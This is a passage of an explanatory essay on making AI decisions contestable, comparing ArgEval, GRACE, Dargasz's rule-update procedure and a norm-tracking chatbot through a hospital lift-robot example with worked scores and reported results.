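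If the robot contains only a network's weights, the patient can still dispute the facts, but nobody can show her an exception or a priority to argue with. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a language model proposes arguments and a separate program evaluates them. Each argument links to the text it came from, and any change a person makes carries through the whole graph of arguments. In the paper's example, a system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. When a doctor adds that this patient has a contraindication, the program recalculates and may advise against the drug.

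### One trip or every trip

A local challenge corrects the result in one case without changing the general procedure. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls a method globally contestable if a challenge over one case can change the procedure so that it does better on other cases of the same kind, by a measure chosen beforehand. The method must also give a faithful account of its procedure, so that people can see what they are changing.

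Their system, ArgEval, takes its arguments from written policies instead of conduct, but a hospital could correct a learned graph in the same way. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the policy documents and lists the available options.
2. For each option, it writes arguments for and against, gives each a starting score between 0 and 1, and states when the argument applies.
3. When a case comes up, the model extracts the relevant facts from a description of it.
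4. A program removes the arguments that don't apply, along with any that depend on them, and calculates a final score for each option.

All cases share the graphs from the first two steps, so correcting these graphs affects every later case where the corrected argument applies.

To calculate the score, the program first combines the arguments on each side:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

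Here v₁ to vₙ are the strengths of the individual arguments. If b is the option's own starting score, s the combined strength of its supporters and a that of its attackers, the final score is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is greater than a
b − b(a − s) otherwise

Suppose the option is "use the patient lift", with a starting score of 0.5, and the robot enters the lift if the final score is above 0.5. Carrying urgent medicine supports the option with a strength of 0.8. The general need to keep the lift free attacks it with a strength of 0.4, and a waiting stretcher attacks it with 0.6. When the robot has urgent medicine and a stretcher is waiting, the combined support s is 0.8 and the combined attack a is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, so the final score is 0.52 and the robot enters. The patient objects, and the hospital raises the strength of the stretcher attack to 0.9.

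| Situation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary load, stretcher waiting | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Urgent load | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Urgent load, stretcher waiting | 0.52 | 0.43 |

If the hospital changed the strength only in the graph for her trip, the next patient on a stretcher would have to make the same complaint. Changing it in the shared graph protects later patients too.

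It doesn't protect them in every case, though. If somebody later added another argument for using the lift, such as "the ward has run out", with a strength of 0.8, the combined support would rise to 0.96 and the robot would again go in ahead of the stretcher. A patient who wants stretchers always to come first needs a strict priority, which a higher number can't guarantee. She may also find it hard to argue that 0.6 should have been 0.9.

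### Correcting advice on brain tumours

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They took nine treatments from four sets of clinical guidelines and invented 360 patients by combining age, general fitness, tumour location, a genetic marker and sex. They used rules reviewed by an oncologist to label each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels.

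The 16 versions of ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of these labels. The researchers think the results vary so much because a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient. To test contestability, they chose a version with moderate results and examined its advice for one patient. That version ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug.

The two mistakes had different causes. In the radiotherapy graph, the arguments for the high dose outweighed correct arguments against it, so the researchers adjusted the scores on both sides. The surgery graph already contained the right objections, so someone who checked only the general graph would have found nothing wrong. The language model had failed to infer from the case description that those objections applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers fixed this by clarifying the descriptions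 of two facts the model had to extract.

The table compares the corrected system with two alternatives that used the same language model. The ranking score measures how well a method puts suitable treatments first, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Labels matched | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 87.75% | 0.958 |
| New argument graph for every patient (most accurate version) | 86.76% | 0.963 |
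| ArgEval before the corrections | 80.09% | 0.965 |
| ArgEval after the corrections | 87.84% | 0.978 |

The corrections from one case brought roughly 250 more labels into line, which put ArgEval about three labels ahead of the language model used alone. Before the corrections, ArgEval generated less than a tenth as much text as the language model did when asked directly.

This shows that a global correction can work, but the conditions were favourable. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could help 120 of them, while real patients differ in many more ways. The scoring was also lenient. Any score from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended" and any from 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended", so a small change near 0.5 could turn a mismatch into a match. The researchers' correction moved the radiotherapy score to just below 0.5.

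They also had the right answers in front of them when they looked for the mistakes. The open questions that Vasileiou and colleagues list for such systems include how easily people can find and correct mistakes, and whether doing so takes longer than working without the machine. Dejl and colleagues leave studies with users to future work.

### Objections that come with a reason

Most people who object to a decision give a reason rather than a number. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that learns from such reasons. GRACE has three parts. One uses explicit rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible, another chooses among them to pursue the machine's goal, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permissible. An adviser who sees the machine do something wrong names the action it should have taken and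 gives the reason.

In one example, an imaginary AI therapist has two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the system does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable. GRACE then adds a rule to report danger when harm is foreseeable and ranks it above the privacy rule.

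If another patient sends the same message but asks the system not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes. Nobody has ranked the two rules, so GRACE permits either action and leaves the choice to the part that pursues the machine's goal. The correction settled only the earlier conflict, and someone who read the rules couldn't predict what the system would do in this one.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by one of GRACE's designers, gives an exact procedure for such updates. Suppose the hospital robot has these rules:

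- R1: In every situation, leave the patient lift free.
- R2: If the medicine is urgent, use the fastest lift.

R2 ranks above R1. The robot arrives with antibiotics while a stretcher is waiting and the patient lift is the fastest. The rules conflict, so it follows R2 and goes in. The ward sister objects that it should have left the lift free because a stretcher was waiting. The robot then updates its rules:

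1. It checks whether it already has a rule that links a waiting stretcher to leaving the lift free. It doesn't, so it adds one as R3.
2. It ranks R3 above every rule it acted on, which here means R2.
3. It fills in any rankings that follow. R3 is above R2 and R2 is above R1, so R3 is above R1.

Next time, R3 will override R2 and the robot will wait. One objection has settled the question that the porters' log left open.

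The result depends on how the sister words her reason. "A stretcher was waiting" also covers an empty stretcher parked by the lift, and the robot would now wait for that too. She also has to choose from facts the robot can recognise. If the patient complains that she was in pain and the robot can't record pain, the procedure can't turn that reason into a rule.

### What a correction leaves unchanged

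Dargasz tested the procedure in a small simulated world, where an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The agent might push people off the bridge, and others might fall into the water and drown. A program acted as the adviser and taught the agent to prioritise rescuing people over not pushing anyone off the bridge.

The agent learned both rules and their order. Over 1,000 test runs, it delivered every package and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which a person ended up in the water. The two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and the agent pushed someone off the bridge each time. Another agent, trained only on rewards, rescued everyone without pushing anybody because it had learned that it could wait a moment and still arrive in time.

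Dargasz replies that the rival had merely learned a quirk of the simulation, and that a real adviser wouldn't know how long a person had before drowning. This reasonably defends the adviser's ranking, but the ranking also stays the same when rescue becomes less likely to succeed. In a harsher version, where every run started with the conflict, the agent saved 413 of 1,000 people from drowning and pushed others off the bridge about 450 times. The thesis acknowledges that such an agent should, in principle, be able to consider consequences.

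The agent could also have the right rules and still not behave as the adviser expected. The adviser wanted it to keep off the bridge while anyone was on it, but its network had learned only to avoid collisions. The adviser kept objecting, and the agent ignored the objections because it already had the rule the adviser was citing. A hospital robot might likewise learn to "leave the lift free" by stopping just outside the doors, where it blocks the stretcher, and further complaints about the same rule would change nothing. GRACE's design addresses this by checking whether the fault was in the rules or in how the machine carried them out, and informing the part responsible.

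A new rule can also stop a machine from doing its job. In another test, the agent had learned a route over a bridge where a person always stood. When Dargasz activated the ban on pushing, the agent kept trying to cross and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. After retraining with the ban in force, it took another bridge and completed every delivery. A hospital that accepts a correction should therefore check that the machine still delivers the medicine.

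### Taking people at their word

People also state norms before anything has gone wrong. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built a chatbot that uses such statements to learn when it may share what users have told it. They distinguish what a person has said from what she believes. If a user named Karli says "do not share my medical records", the system infers that she doesn't want her mother to know her prescriptions, but Karli may not have thought to mention an exception.

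The system keeps quiet unless it has permission, and it resolves conflicts by how broad each statement is and, in some cases, which came later:

- A later, narrower permission creates an exception. After a general ban, Karli can still allow the system to tell her husband about her prescriptions.
- A later ban that covers everything in an earlier permission cancels it.
- A ban that covers only part of a permission applies to that part, whichever came first.

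The chatbot gave the right answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict the researchers had defined. These dialogues used simple sentences and concerned only one kind of action, sharing people's likes and dislikes.

The rules may still misread what a person wants. If Karli says the system must tell her children about her health, and later says "do not share my medical records", the system will stop telling the children. She may have been thinking only of strangers. The system also treats "must" as "may", so her original instruction never required it to tell the children anything. The system would be safer if it told her what her new statement would change and asked her to confirm the change.

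### Who gets to correct the robot

Jahn and colleagues always give the adviser the final say, and the adviser can be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts or a set of principles the public has agreed on. In a hospital the adviser could easily be the ward staff, who would notice when the robot delayed them but might never hear from a patient it delayed. Jiminy has the same weakness, since it represents only the stakeholders somebody thought to include.

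Dargasz accepts that not everyone should have this authority, and points to research on voting and public deliberation as a way to choose advisers. Dargasz also suggests involving ethicists and starting with rules that a wide range of ethical theories support. Ethicists might notice a bad reason, but like the ward sister, they don't represent patients. The hospital could instead let anyone object, have a panel that includes patients rule on each objection, and give a reason for each rejection.

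### When one objection affects everyone

Dejl and colleagues could count the spread of a correction as a benefit because they had labels that defined good advice. The hospital has no such labels for its lift. If the robot starts to wait for stretchers, a patient on the fourth floor who had no part in the complaint will get her antibiotics later.

The hospital can at least find out who would be affected before it changes the rule. Among the 1,000 arrivals in the earlier example, the new rule would affect only the five with both urgent medicine and a stretcher. Staff could look up how long each delivery would have waited and ask the wards whether the delay would have mattered. If so, the hospital could apologise to the patient on the stretcher and keep the rule, or add an exception for the most urgent drugs.

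Karli's instructions avoid this problem because they concern information about her. Olson and colleagues keep each person's norms separate, and their system can't weigh one person's norms against another's, so if two patients want the same lift, someone has to decide between them.

### A rule that keeps changing

Every successful challenge also makes the rule harder to know, which conflicts with Fuller's demand for constancy. Scores make this worse, because a small adjustment can reverse a result. Yin and colleagues want rankings to stay stable when evidence or weights change slightly, but say it is unclear whether existing methods ensure this.

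The hospital could collect objections and revise the rule twice a year, changing it immediately only when somebody might get hurt. Explicit rules make this easier because a notice can state the change in one sentence: "From 1 March, the robot waits for stretchers even when it is carrying urgent medicine." If the hospital retrained a network instead, it might not know what had changed.

### Explaining a practice and justifying it

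Suppose the porters have always let private patients use the lift first, and the robot has learned to do the same. An accurate notice and a successful audit wouldn't show that the rule was fair.

People can easily mistake acceptance for justification, as an older simulation illustrates. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) created agents that decide whether to let a phone ring in places such as homes, meetings and libraries. An agent can explain its choice by citing the norms behind it. A neighbour considers the cited norms that it shares, and penalises the agent if the neighbour would still have chosen differently.

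In a society whose members cared equally about everyone's payoffs, the agents affected by an action saw it as complying with the norms 89% of the time with explanations and 56% without. But the norm that spread was to let the phone ring every time, even in a library. Part of the improvement came from how the simulation counted benefits. A neighbour normally lost one point when someone answered a call in a library, but gained one point if it accepted the explanation, as though it now welcomed the noise.

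In a society of selfish agents, explanations raised perceived compliance from 49% to 68%, although similar norms emerged with and without them. The neighbours accepted selfish reasons because they would have acted the same way. Porters who all favour private patients would probably accept each other's explanations too.

Dargasz argues that an agent's actions are morally justifiable if sound reasons support them, and that designers can pursue this without first settling which ethical theory is true. However, whether the reasons are sound depends on the adviser, and Dargasz warns against a system whose legitimacy rests solely on popular approval. If a machine's only recorded reason for a rule is that porters usually behave that way, a patient can at least see that nobody has yet defended the rule.

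Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would entitle the patient to hear such a defence. The hospital could say that patients on stretchers can't use the stairs, which would be a good reason to let them take the lift first even if most porters didn't. It would have to find a reason of that kind for putting private patients first, or change the rule.
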